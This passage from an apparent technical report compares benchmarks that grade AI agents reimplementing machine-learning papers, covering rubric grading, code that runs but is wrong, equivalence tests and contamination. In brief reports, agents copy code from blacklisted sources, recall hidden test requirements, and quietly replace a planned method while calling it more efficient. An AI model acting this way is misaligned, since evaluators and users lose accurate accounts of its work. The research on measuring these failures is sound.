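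Scores also varied widely between runs on the same paper. With the iterative scaffold, o3-mini scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% on one paper about statistical inference. On the physics-informed networks paper, o1 scored 21.4%, 0.0% and 28.9%. Scores varied widely between papers too. Claude's average ranged from 5.4% on one reinforcement learning paper to 41.4% on the statistical inference paper. (Claude's per-paper scores in the appendix average 19.8%, not 21.0%, but that difference is small compared with this variation.) Starace and colleagues recommend that users of the benchmark do several runs per paper.

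The human baseline came from eight recruits who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. They made three independent attempts at each of four papers, with each person working on the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time and could use assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks. The attempt at one paper stopped after 24 hours of work, so the final comparison uses the other three: the FRE paper, one on simulation-based inference and one on steering language models.

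On those three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. In the first hours o1 was ahead because it wrote a lot of code quickly while the humans were presumably still reading. Its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

The comparison probably overstates the humans' lead. Their score is the best of three attempts, whereas Starace and colleagues plot o1's scores as averages over three runs. They also chose the humans for their confidence with each paper. On the other hand, the humans, who were machine-learning PhDs, had no special knowledge of the rubrics either, and the choice of attempts does not easily explain why o1's score levelled off. The levelling-off suggests that o1 could not use extra time to find and repair what was missing from its first version.

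### Why the split is not the runnable-but-wrong gap

Most of the drop in o1's scores, from 43.3% for Code Development to 0.0% for results, comes between Code Development and Execution. It mainly reflects code that o1 wrote but never successfully ran, so it is a poor measure of code that runs but is wrong.

The running times support this. The scripts had up to 12 hours on the fresh machine but ran for 5.5 minutes on average. Training the FRE encoder takes 150,000 steps, so a script that finished it in 5.5 minutes would need about 450 steps a second and would have no time left to train the policy. A few scripts may have run much longer than the average, but most must have crashed early, run a much smaller version of the experiments, or left most of them out. Starace and colleagues similarly conclude that the models were good at writing a lot of code but not at integrating, testing and running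 it.

Treating Execution leaves as attempts is only a rough approximation, but it gives o1 an r of 0.045. Its gap r − f can then be at most 4.5 percentage points, because so little ran.

If code ran but implemented the method incorrectly, an Execution leaf in the rubric would pass while a Code Development leaf for the same experiment would fail. If the grader overlooked the error, both leaves would pass and the Result Match leaf would fail. But a shortened training run, random variation, or a false claim in the paper could also make only the Result Match leaf fail.

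The published scores don't show how often either pattern occurred, because they average each type of leaf separately. Someone with the individual grades could look for the patterns, but would have to match the leaves by hand, because the rubrics put earlier steps before later ones without recording which Code Development leaves an Execution leaf depends on. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could include a graph of these dependencies, which would make PaperBench much more useful for measuring semantic errors.

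The human scores are another reason not to assume that a failed Result Match leaf means the code is wrong. The best human attempts lost points at the same stages as the agents. A person who writes correct code but runs out of time before the last training run finishes still fails the leaf. Time when experiments ran unattended counted toward the 48 hours, so long runs left less time for other work. The human Result Match score is also imprecise because the three papers have only 43 such leaves, seven of them from FRE.

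The human and agent rows in the table can't be compared directly, because the human scores cover three papers and the agents' scores cover all 20. Those three may be easier or harder than the rest.

More recent agents seem to lose points later in the process. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark of 93 replication tasks across scientific disciplines, reports that GPT-6-Astra scored 72.7% on modelling, 69.4% on execution and 52.8% on validation, which covers reproducing the key results. The large drop now comes at validation rather than between writing the code and running it, although these stages don't correspond exactly to PaperBench's leaf types. One possible cause of the drop is code that runs but is wrong.

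### What a Code Development leaf records

A pass on a Code Development leaf means only that a reader thought the code looked correct. Starace and colleagues say they added the other two leaf types partly because nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it.

Readers of code tend to miss small logical errors like the flooring slip in FRE. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, describes 50 cases in which a model grader that could not run code gave a different score from human annotators. The grader was too generous in 31 of them, and in 19 of these the code looked plausible but contained a small logical error such as an off-by-one boundary or a wrong variable.

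Broadly worded leaves add to the risk. *AutoReproduce* (2025), which presents an agent for repeating AI experiments, warns that model graders may overrate code when they compare it with a paper's text, because code that is only broadly similar can match a general description. Many different encoders could satisfy a leaf that requires only that an encoder network exist.

A grader can also fail a leaf that the code satisfies. If it reads only some of the files, it may miss the relevant function, and under its instructions anything that seems to be missing counts as a failure. When Starace and colleagues compared o3-mini's grades with those of human experts, agreement was lowest on Code Development leaves. The 43.3% for o1 could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much of its code was correct, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

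### PaperBench Code-Dev

Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades only the Code Development leaves. It skips the clean re-run, so it needs no graphics processor for that step, and it cuts grading costs by about 85%. With the iterative scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on this variant and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

The small tree from earlier shows why the variant gives higher scores. Without the Execution and Result Match leaves, the experiment branch has only one leaf left, and that leaf passed. The branch's score rises from 0.25 to 1, and the root becomes

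(3 × 0.75 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.85.

The same repository earns 55% on the full rubric and 85% on the reduced one, and its evaluation still has never run.

A Code-Dev score is a weak guide to the full score. For o1, the correlation between the two was 0.48, which means that differences in the Code-Dev score account for about 23% of the variation in the full score. Some correlation is built in, because the Code Development leaves are part of the full benchmark too. Starace and colleagues fitted the line

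full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05,

which turns o1's 43.4% into 24.5%. The line comes from a single model whose code rarely ran, so there is no good reason to apply it to a newer agent. They recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy preliminary indication.

Researchers have nevertheless used Code-Dev widely, mostly because of its price. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) cites the expense of running submissions as its reason for using Code-Dev. It uses three of the benchmark's papers and grades with GPT-4o-mini, although that was the weakest model grader in Starace and colleagues' comparison and only moderately better than random guessing. This may be good enough for comparing two versions of the same agent, if the grader's mistakes affect both equally, but the scores are weak evidence of whether either version implements the papers correctly.

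The more serious problem arises when people treat Code-Dev scores as measures of replication. *DeepCode* (2025) presents a system that scored 75.9% on the three papers from the human baseline, and concludes that it surpasses "PhD-level human experts in reproduction accuracy". The human score in this comparison is 72.4%, from the Code Development column of the table above. The human participants were working on the full task and spent part of their 48 hours getting experiments to run, which Code-Dev doesn't reward. The 3.5-point difference is also smaller than the 4.5-point margin *DeepCode* reports for its own score. The comparison does support the narrower claim that a model grader rated the system's code about as complete as the best human code. This is impressive, and agents of early 2025 could not have done it, but it didn't require reproducing any results.

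Some comparisons mix the two benchmarks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe runnable but unfaithful code as a recurring failure. Their system, *ReproAgent*, keeps a list of the paper's requirements and checks each generated file against it. They evaluate it on Code-Dev, where it averages 73.7%. Their table of individual papers lists the basic scaffold at 16.6% on a paper about pruning language models and 24.8% on the simulation-based inference paper. These scores match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the full benchmark, as do the iterative scaffold's scores on the two papers. The table lists an improvement of 51.2 points over the basic scaffold on the pruning paper, but part of that comes from a newer model and part from dropping two of the three types of leaf, so it can't be attributed to the system's design. Comparisons between systems that were all tested on Code-Dev don't have this problem.

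### Copied code and remembered code

Both versions of the benchmark depend on the agent writing the code itself. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for blacklisted addresses and checked the hits by hand. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and set those scores to zero. Six of these runs were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o, so the violations did not affect the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1. A text search will miss a copy of the code at an address that isn't on the list, so 10 is a minimum.

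The search can't detect what a model remembers from training. The original code for almost all of the 20 papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought contamination was unlikely to affect the models they tested, because the papers were recent, but they warned that it could inflate the scores of later models. That warning applies to any model with training data from after the middle of 2024.

The rubrics have been public since April 2025, and remembering a rubric may help an agent more than remembering the code. A rubric lists exactly what the grader will check, while the authors' repositories have gaps and no `reproduce.sh`. The leaf about 32 reward bins appears in a figure of the PaperBench paper, so a model can have seen it without seeing the rubric files.

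Other benchmarks show evidence of this kind of leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites recent audits in which an agent, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it. Its predecessor never did. The agent kept following the remembered requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. In the paper's own experiments, some base models (models not yet trained as assistants) could write out complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. None of this shows that current models have memorised PaperBench, but its test material has been public long enough that a high score from a new model needs some check for memorisation.

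OpenAI keeps another set of papers private for its own use. If a new model did much better on the public papers than on private ones of similar difficulty, leaked rubrics would be a likely explanation. Leaked code would be harder to detect this way, because code for the private papers may be online too.

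## Tests that compare the agent's code with the authors' code

An equivalence test compares the output of the agent's code with the output of the authors' code. It can catch errors that a person reading the code might overlook, such as a wrong sign in a loss function, which usually changes the number the function returns. Once the test exists, grading is automatic and needs no expert. Building the test is the hard part, because a careless one can pass wrong code or fail correct code.

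### How to build one

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built such tests for 36 papers on language processing in *SciReplicate-Bench*. To isolate the code that implements a paper's contribution, they found the lines for each algorithm and gathered any scattered ones into a single function. They dropped papers whose code was too fragmented for this.

They then mask the function. The agent receives the function's name, its arguments, and a description of its inputs and outputs, along with the paper and the rest of the repository.

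The reference implementation must give the same output on every run. The builders therefore fix the random seed, which determines the random values a program draws, and replace operations whose order can vary, such as looping over an unordered set. They take ten test cases per task from the datasets used in the authors' repository and run the reference on them to get the correct outputs. Because different machines can produce slightly different numbers, Xiang and colleagues tell users to run the reference and the agent's code on the same computer.

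The last choice is how much difference to tolerate between the two programs' outputs. Two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order and disagree in the seventh digit, so a test that requires exact equality can fail correct code. Text needs a looser tolerance than numbers. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares numerical outputs by their difference, but for some tasks that produce text it accepts any output that scores above a threshold on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Ding and colleagues warn that too loose a tolerance can make an automatic check as uninformative as letting the agent grade itself.

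Benchmark builders finally insert the agent's function into the repository and run it on every input. In SciReplicate-Bench, a function passes only if its output matches that of the authors' code in every test case. Preparing each paper for the benchmark took about 12 hours on average.

### A test that gets two programs backwards

The FRE method from earlier sections illustrates both kinds of mistake. Suppose a masked function clips six rewards to between −1 and 1, shuffles them, and passes four to the encoder and two to the decoder. The test uses the rewards 0.2, −0.7, 0.9, 0.0, 0.4 and −0.1 with a fixed seed, and the shuffle puts them in the order −0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0, −0.7, 0.4.

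Agent A does not clip the rewards. Agent B clips them, but takes the decoder's two rewards from the front of the shuffled list instead of the back.

| Program | Clips rewards | Encoder receives | Decoder receives | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' code | yes | −0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0 | −0.7, 0.4 | reference |
| Agent A | no | −0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0 | −0.7, 0.4 | pass |
| Agent B | yes | 0.2, 0.0, −0.7, 0.4 | −0.1, 0.9 | fail |

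Agent A's code passes even though it is wrong, because no reward in the test lies outside the range. Given a reward of 1.6, the authors' function would return 1 and Agent A's would return 1.6. Agent B's correct code fails, although its split is as random as the authors'.

A builder who looks for the first mistake can easily prevent it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) counts a test as successful only if the reference passes it and programs with known faults fail it. A builder who followed this rule would write a version of the function without clipping, see that it passes the test, and add a reward outside the clipping range to the test inputs.

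The second mistake is harder to prevent. Fixing the seed makes the authors' function repeatable, but the agent's code can still produce different output if it uses the random values in a different order. The builder can move the shuffle out of the function and supply the shuffled order as an input. Alternatively, the test can check properties instead of exact values. Every reward should appear once, and over many seeds each should go to the decoder a third of the time.

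A similar problem has come up in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun authors' released code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a script that sets its random seed once, at the start. If an agent reruns only the bootstrap calculation, which resamples the data many times, it draws different samples than the full pipeline would, even though it is running the authors' own code. The paper lists this among the threats to the benchmark's validity.

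### Two faults that a value test can miss

Yan and colleagues reproduce a function written by an agent that is wrong but would pass a badly chosen test. The agent, running OpenAI's o4-mini, had to implement the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The correct loss multiplies a difference of log-probabilities by a constant β, but the agent's code divided it by β.

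If the difference is 2 and β is 0.1, the correct loss is about 0.598, and the agent's is practically zero. If β is 1, multiplying and dividing by β give the same answer, and both losses are about 0.127. According to the description in the code, β is typically between 0.1 and 0.5, so a test with realistic settings catches the error, but a builder who sets β to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple would miss it.

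Some semantic errors leave the output unchanged on every input. The authors' code for TDPO, a variant of DPO that Yan and colleagues also include, detaches one term of the loss. The term still counts towards the loss, but training does not adjust the model to change it. If an agent's code left out this step, the function would return the same loss, but training would push the model further from its starting point on the preferred answers. To find this error, a test has to compare gradients as well as losses, because gradients determine how training changes the model's weights.

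Faults in tests can greatly change scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports pass rates before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The average pass rate rose from 5.0% to 69.2% on one repaired task and from 5.0% to 80.0% on another. On a third, a broken setup had left the checker without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. Repairing that task lowered the pass rate from 53.3% to 36.7%.

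### ResearchCodeBench and an estimate of the gap

ResearchCodeBench has 212 tasks in which a model implements a new machine learning method. According to Ding and colleagues, the tasks cover the novel contributions of papers from 2024 and 2025, and the benchmark's builders deliberately used work published after the models' training data ended. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports that the best model scored 37.3% and that 58.6% of errors were semantic errors in code that ran.

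These two figures allow a rough estimate of the runnable-but-wrong gap:

failed tasks = 1 − 0.373 = 0.627

runnable but wrong = 0.627 × 0.586 ≈ 0.367

all running code = 0.373 + 0.367 = 0.740

share of running code that is wrong = 0.367 / 0.740 ≈ 0.50.

By this estimate, about 37% of tasks end in code that runs but is wrong, which is about half of the tasks where the code runs.

The calculation assumes that the 58.6% applies to the best model, although the survey doesn't specify which models' errors it covers. Even if only 40% of the best model's errors were semantic, 25% of tasks would still end in code that runs but is wrong, which would be 40% of all the code that runs. If 80% were semantic, 50% of tasks would end this way, which would be 57% of the code that runs.

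The calculation also assumes that the only failing code that runs to the end is code with semantic errors, and that both percentages count every task equally. If other failing code also ran to the end, the gap would be larger. Finally, the calculation treats every failed test as evidence of wrong code. Some failures may instead come from valid variants like Agent B's or from errors in the reference code, which would make the true gap smaller.

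For comparison, *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data science code, found that 45.4% of programs across all its models were correct, 32.9% gave a wrong answer, 20.4% crashed and 1.3% ran out of time. So 78.3% of programs ran to completion, and 42% of those gave a wrong answer. The tasks don't come from papers, so the similarity to the estimate may be partly luck, but it makes a figure near one half more plausible.

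The gap can also be large in bigger programs. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), agents modernise whole repositories. Every agent's code built at least 95% of the time, but the best agent passed only 48.2% of the tests.

### SciReplicate-Bench

SciReplicate-Bench contains 100 tasks from 36 papers published in 2024. Xiang and colleagues tested seven models, including o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. One part of their agent searches the paper and the work it cites. The other part searches the repository and the web, and runs code. The best score was 39%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with both parts. The same model scored 7% without tools.

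Xiang and colleagues also report how often the generated code had what they call syntax errors. They attribute most of the errors that remain when both parts are used to incorrect use of other code in the repository, so they seem to use the term for failures to run in general. If so, the gap follows directly from their results. The table shows averages over all the models, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

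| Tools available | Fails to run | Passes all tests | Runs but is wrong | Wrong, as a share of running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 5.4% | 14.3% | 73% |
| Paper search only | 83.3% | 4.8% | 12.0% | 72% |
| Repository search and execution only | 29.4% | 21.0% | 49.6% | 70% |
| Both | 24.9% | 23.5% | 51.6% | 69% |

Nearly four times as much code ran with both sets of tools as with neither. But the share of running code that was wrong hardly changed, so the gap between the share of code that ran and the share that was correct grew from 14 to 52 percentage points. We would expect this if running and fixing code removes crashes but not semantic errors.

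Some of the 51.6% is not the models' fault. An algorithm can have several valid implementations, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences between them can change the output. Papers also leave out details. Xiang and colleagues compared every paper with its code by hand, listed what was missing or contradictory, and gave the list to three models. Most of the missing details were hyperparameters, safeguards against numerical problems such as division by zero, ordinary choices such as how to split the data, and programming techniques such as early stopping.

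The extra information raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 22% to 47%, but GPT-4o-mini rose only from 17% to 22%, and o3-mini at low effort from 18% to 22%. Missing details were not the main obstacle for these two weaker models. DeepSeek-V3 still failed more than half of the tasks, so missing details explain only some of the failures.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models understand the algorithms but struggle to implement them. They base this on comments that each model had to write above the steps in its code. GPT-4o matched these comments with the steps of the reference. A score based on the matches and on how data flows between the steps averaged 0.73 out of 1, even when the models had no tools. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the prompt required models to link each comment to the paper's description and leave out implementation details. A model could therefore do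 well by restating the description in the right order. For example, a model that confuses multiplying by β with dividing by it can still write a correct comment about applying β.

### LMR-Bench: tests, a model grader and humans

LMR-Bench is smaller, with 28 tasks from 23 papers on language models and natural language processing, but it graded every attempt in three ways. Yan and colleagues wrote around three test cases per task, with some help from language models. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, first with a single prompt containing the paper and the relevant code, and then as agents in OpenHands, an open-source agent system.

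A model grader then compared each function with the reference and sorted it into one of three categories: completely correct, right logic but faulty implementation, or wrong logic. Human experts used the same categories.

| System | Passes all tests | Completely correct (model grader) | Completely correct (humans) | Wrong logic (model grader) | Wrong logic (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 39.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
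| GPT-4.1, single prompt | 42.9% | 7.1% | 32.1% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| o4-mini, single prompt | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 53.6% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o, agent | 25.0% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1, agent | 32.1% | 17.9% | 32.1% | 67.9% | 42.9% |
| o4-mini, agent | 35.7% | 35.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 39.3% |

The results differ most for GPT-4.1 with a single prompt. It passed the tests on 12 of the 28 tasks, but the humans rated only nine of its functions completely correct, and the model grader only two. At least ten functions therefore passed every test even though the grader did not rate them completely correct. The grader put 18 functions in the "wrong logic" category, leaving only ten others, so at least two of the 18 passed the tests.

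Yan and colleagues mainly blame the grader, which saw the reference code and tended to treat differences from it as errors, even where the agent had found another correct way to do the same thing. In nearly all the disagreements between the grader and the humans, the humans had accepted a function that the grader rejected. However, the humans often judged the logic of unfamiliar but plausible code to be correct even when its output was wrong.

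An overly strict grader can't be the whole explanation, because the humans also withheld full marks from at least three of the 12 functions that passed. With only around three test cases per task, some wrong functions probably passed because no test input triggered the error. The graders also had to consider cases the tests may not have covered, such as empty inputs. The human count of nine is probably closest to the truth for GPT-4.1, because it isn't affected by the small number of test cases or the grader's preference for the reference.

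Code that experts judge correct can also fail the tests. With o4-mini as the agent, the experts judged 11 functions completely correct, but only 10 functions passed the tests, so at least one of those 11 failed.

All three models passed fewer tests as agents than with a single prompt. The drops were four, three and two tasks, and the human ratings hardly changed, so this is weak evidence of a real decline. Yan and colleagues nevertheless take it as a sign that agents have trouble with whole repositories.

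Yan and colleagues also sorted the agents' failures by cause. The percentages fit the 58 agent attempts that failed their tests:

| Cause | Share | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of the task | 43.1% | 25 |
| Fragile or faulty code | 27.6% | 16 |
| Failure to use something defined in another file | 13.8% | 8 |
| Failure to read the paper's PDF correctly, or a request blocked by the model's safety policy | 15.5% | 9 |

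The DPO function that divided by β belongs to the first group. An example from the third group is an agent's loss function for SimPO, another method for training on preferences. The agent made up a margin of 1.0 and left out β, although the surrounding class already stored both values. In a blocked request, the model's provider rejected the agent's prompt as a possible policy violation and the function stayed empty, so the result can't be used to judge whether the agent understood the paper.

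These causes don't give another estimate of the gap because they mix crashes with semantic errors. For example, the "fragile or faulty" group includes both syntax errors and logical mistakes.

### Newer models and the tests they write

The models in these studies are old. Kong and colleagues' survey covers work up to June 2026 but still reports 37.3% for ResearchCodeBench and 39% for SciReplicate-Bench. The 39% comes from a model from early 2025. Neither figure is a good guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

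Results from engineering suggest that current models would do much better, although the test was closer to writing code from a complete description than to implementing a paper. Hamdi and colleagues tested 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend and vibrate. Each task specified the formulas, inputs and required behaviour in detail. The researchers compared each function with a reference on fixed inputs, and the best model passed 87.1% of the time without being able to run its code.

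Even strong models were inconsistent. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it had a 96.5% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. If the three programs differ, a user without a reference implementation still has to work out which one is correct.

An agent implementing a paper without released code has to write its own tests. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 attempts in which agents finished and submitted incorrect code. In 73.1% of them, the agent's tests covered too little. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which many wrong programs also pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the FRE encoder rounds to the nearest bin will write a test that expects bin 16 for a reward of 0.49, and its code will pass.

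In an exploratory experiment, giving the coding and the testing to separate agents raised the chance that all three attempts were correct to 88.8%. This works best if the tester doesn't share the coder's misunderstanding, which is hard to guarantee when both read the same ambiguous sentence.

Writing good tests is also a different skill from writing good code. Tests from the model that wrote the best implementations accepted the reference and rejected the known faulty programs only 49.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the model that wrote the best tests. Benchmark builders who let a model write their tests should therefore run those tests on faulty programs as well as on the reference.

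### What the surrounding code supplies

An agent filling in a masked function gets a lot of help. The DPO task gave the agent the function's name, all its arguments, the shape of each input, the typical range of β, a list of the three values to return and instructions on which arguments to ignore. An agent working only from the paper would have to decide that such a function should exist, what inputs it should take and where to call it. Arguments can also reveal choices that the paper omits or that the agent would otherwise have to look up. If a masked FRE function had an argument called `num_bins` with a default of 32, the agent would not need to find that number in the appendix.

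In SciReplicate-Bench, giving agents access to the repository and the ability to run code raised their average score from 5.4% to 21.0%. Adding a search of the full paper raised it only to 23.5%, partly because every agent already had the passage describing the algorithm. These results suggest that much of what the benchmark measures is the ability to fit a function into someone else's program.

Isolating the function more completely removes this help, but also makes the task less like research. For *SCICODEPILE*, Sun, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 200 tests for scientific code, using only functions that don't depend on a surrounding class and replacing outside libraries with simple stand-ins. They acknowledge that this is simpler than real scientific work, yet the best model, GPT-5.4-mini, solved only 12.3% of the tasks on the first attempt. The 87.1% score in finite element analysis is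 higher partly because that later study used stronger models, but the gap also suggests that scores on function tests depend heavily on which tasks the builders choose and how fully they describe them.

Masking a function also tests only the agent's code for that function. The authors' code already loads the data, splits it, passes the parameters to the optimizer and computes the final score. Several of the silent bugs from the start of this report, such as test examples in the training set or parameters missing from the optimizer, occur in those steps. An agent that writes one function in a working repository has few opportunities to introduce them.

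Errors also add up in a whole program. If an agent gets each function right 90% of the time and a method needs ten functions, all ten will be right only 35% of the time, assuming independent errors. Real errors tend to cluster, which would raise that figure, but a score on single functions probably still overstates how often an agent gets complete implementations right. The AutoExperiment benchmark tests this more directly by masking different numbers of functions and then having the agent run the experiments.

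Contamination may raise the scores further. LMR-Bench uses papers from the previous five years, and the code for popular methods such as DPO has been public for much of that time. Xiang and colleagues chose papers from 2024 and rearranged the authors' code to reduce the risk, but the original repositories are probably in the training data of newer models. Xiang and colleagues also let their agent search the web, where those repositories are public.

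The most basic limit of these tests is that they need a reference implementation. A researcher who already has the authors' code seldom needs an agent to write it again, so agents are most useful for papers without released code, where nobody can run this kind of test. Those papers may also differ from the tested ones. SciReplicate-Bench and LMR-Bench include only papers with working, reasonably well-organised repositories, and authors who maintain such repositories may also describe their methods more carefully.

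## Checking the code against the paper claim by claim

When a paper has no released code, a checker can still read the agent's code alongside it and label every difference. Reading requires no training runs, and it can identify the line at fault, unlike a failed test or a result that doesn't match the paper's.

### Cutting a paper into units

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides 30 machine learning papers from 2025 conferences into 1,491 Semantic Alignment Units. Each unit is a single implementation decision that its paper states in an identifiable place and that a reader can check without running the code. The papers have between 22 and 94 units each, about 50 on average.

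Language models propose the units. A filter first removes text that needs no code. Three agents then search for numbers, methods and experimental protocols, reading one to three sections at a time because models miss details late in a long document. People review every proposed unit, which takes one to two hours per paper. They rejected about 17% of the units, often because an agent had mistaken an earlier paper's method or a reported result for a requirement.

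Hu and colleagues call a silent departure from the paper "drift" and sort it into four categories, which they developed by reading a model grader's comments on 312 failed leaves from PaperBench papers.

| Category | Units | Example of drift | Mean score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 523 | 10,000 training levels instead of 900,000 | 0.290 |
| Method or formula | 503 | A specialised attention step replaced by a generic one | 0.244 |
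| Experimental protocol | 300 | Three datasets loaded instead of 17 | 0.160 |
| Step ordering | 165 | A four-phase pipeline merged into one phase | 0.190 |

A unit can contain only what the paper says, so an agent that rounds in the FRE example would lose no credit. SA-Bench therefore applies something close to the text standard.

### One unit on the five-level scale

A model grader, GPT-5.5, scores each unit at one of five levels. Its instructions include the example unit "Adam optimizer, lr=0.001", where Adam is a common algorithm for updating a network's weights and lr is the learning rate. The programs in the 0.75 and 0.25 rows below come from those instructions, and the other rows show how the general rules apply to the same unit.

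| Score | Level | Agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faithful | Adam with a rate of 0.001 |
| 0.75 | Minor deviation | Adam with 0.003, or the variant AdamW with 0.001 |
| 0.5 | Key omission | Adam with 0.005 |
| 0.25 | Core substitution | SGD, a simpler algorithm, with 0.1 |
| 0 | Absent | No optimizer |

The levels are less distinct than their numeric scores make them appear. The general rules also give 0 to logic that directly contradicts the paper, and using SGD in place of Adam arguably contradicts it. The instructions give 0.75 for using AdamW in place of Adam, on the grounds that the swap does not change a paper's conclusions. This is usually reasonable, but in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, AdamW by default shrinks the weights a little at every step and Adam does not. The swap can therefore add a form of regularisation that the paper never mentions.

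A paper's score is the unweighted average of its units' scores, so a wrong loss function can lower the score by as little as a wrong batch size does. An average of 0.5 can mean that half the units are perfect and half are missing, or that every unit is half right.

### What SA-Bench found

Hu and colleagues tested four models with three scaffolds. BasicAgent is a simple loop with a command shell and file tools. OpenHands is designed to run code and respond to the errors. PaperCoder, from *Paper2Code* (2025), plans a repository, analyses what each file needs and then writes the code in one pass.

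| Model | BasicAgent | PaperCoder | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.272 | 0.301 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.082 |

The overall average score is 0.221. About 39% of the 17,892 judgements were zeros, and the rates for the four categories imply that about 5% were full marks. Most of the remaining units were partly right. Stronger models than these four now exist.

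OpenHands hardly helped the two stronger models, which fits the earlier evidence that running and fixing code removes crashes rather than semantic errors. The comparison is loose, though, because BasicAgent could run code too. The 45-minute limit per paper also doesn't seem to have held for PaperCoder, since one of its runs lasted almost two hours.

Scores were highest for numbers, which an agent can copy, and lowest for protocols, which need several parts to be right at once. In Hu and colleagues' results, the categories came in the same order for nine of the 12 combinations of model and scaffold, although they write that this was true of all 12. The three exceptions include GPT-4o with BasicAgent, which did worst on numbers.

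A low protocol score doesn't show that the method is wrong, because a program that lacks a baseline may otherwise be faithful. Some units also require work that an agent can't do. The paper on SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in images and videos, describes a three-phase process for collecting data with human annotators. An agent that wrote only a data loader scored 0 on that unit. The 0.301 is therefore not an estimate of how often programs are faithful. Nobody ran the code, so the runnable-but-wrong gap can't be calculated either.

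Other failures on the same paper are clear departures. Claude with OpenHands replaced SAM 2's multi-stage image encoder with a standard one and its attention over stored video frames with a generic version. Hu and colleagues see a general tendency to fall back on familiar designs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes how this happened in one run, where an agent had to combine two published methods but hit time limits after 1% of the training steps. It then rewrote the training script around a simpler method and described the change as "vastly more efficient". A reader who knows the plan can see such a swap in the code immediately, while a disappointing final score could have many causes.

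The way SA-Bench assigns zeros is a more serious problem. Before the grader runs, five simple rules, such as whether a search of the repository finds a unit's keywords, give a zero to 30–40% of the units. Since 39% of all judgements were zeros, these rules must account for at least three-quarters of them. An agent that implements a unit correctly under unexpected names can score 0 without any model reading its code. For the other units, the grader receives only the two best-matching snippets from the repository.

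This also casts doubt on the explanation for the zeros. Hu and colleagues attribute 40.8% of them to unrelated code under recognisable names and 16.2% to placeholders, based on keywords in the written explanations. These two categories make up 57% of the zeros, but the grader can have assigned at most a quarter of the zeros, so it can't have read the code in all of those cases.

Human reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen scores against the evidence and agreed with about 87%. Most disagreements were about whether a method was incomplete (0.5) or replaced (0.25). If the reviewers looked only at the snippets the search found, they would not have noticed correct code that it missed.

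### Reading in both directions

SA-Bench can also miss what an agent adds, because its units come from the paper. For example, a program that quietly discards difficult training examples may still satisfy every unit.

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the paper and the code in both directions. Some agents take claims from the paper and look for them in the code, while others pick out notable steps in the code and look for them in the paper. Each item is labelled matched, partial, mismatch or unfound. An unfound claim counts as a code omission, and an unfound step counts as a paper omission.

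Reading in both directions produces two kinds of false alarm. One is over-interpretation, in which a model interprets a broad sentence as requiring one specific implementation and reports code that uses another. For example, a model that interprets the FRE paper as calling for flooring would report code that rounds. *Dude* uses a second agent to check such reports against the paper's wording. The other is over-reporting of trivial code. A filter is meant to remove these reports, but what counts as trivial depends on the paper. Storing numbers in 8 bits matters in a paper about compressing models, but usually not in one about a new form of attention.

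The test used the 92 real discrepancies that Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected. The results below are for GPT-5.4.

| Method | Known discrepancies found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| Several agents, both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| *Dude* | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Even the single agent scored higher than the 46.7% that the best models reached in the original study. The precision figures exclude valid discrepancies that the system reported but nobody had recorded before.

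These tests compared papers with code that people released. The same procedure should work on an agent's code, where a "paper omission" would be a choice the agent made without support from the text.

### Requirements lost between files

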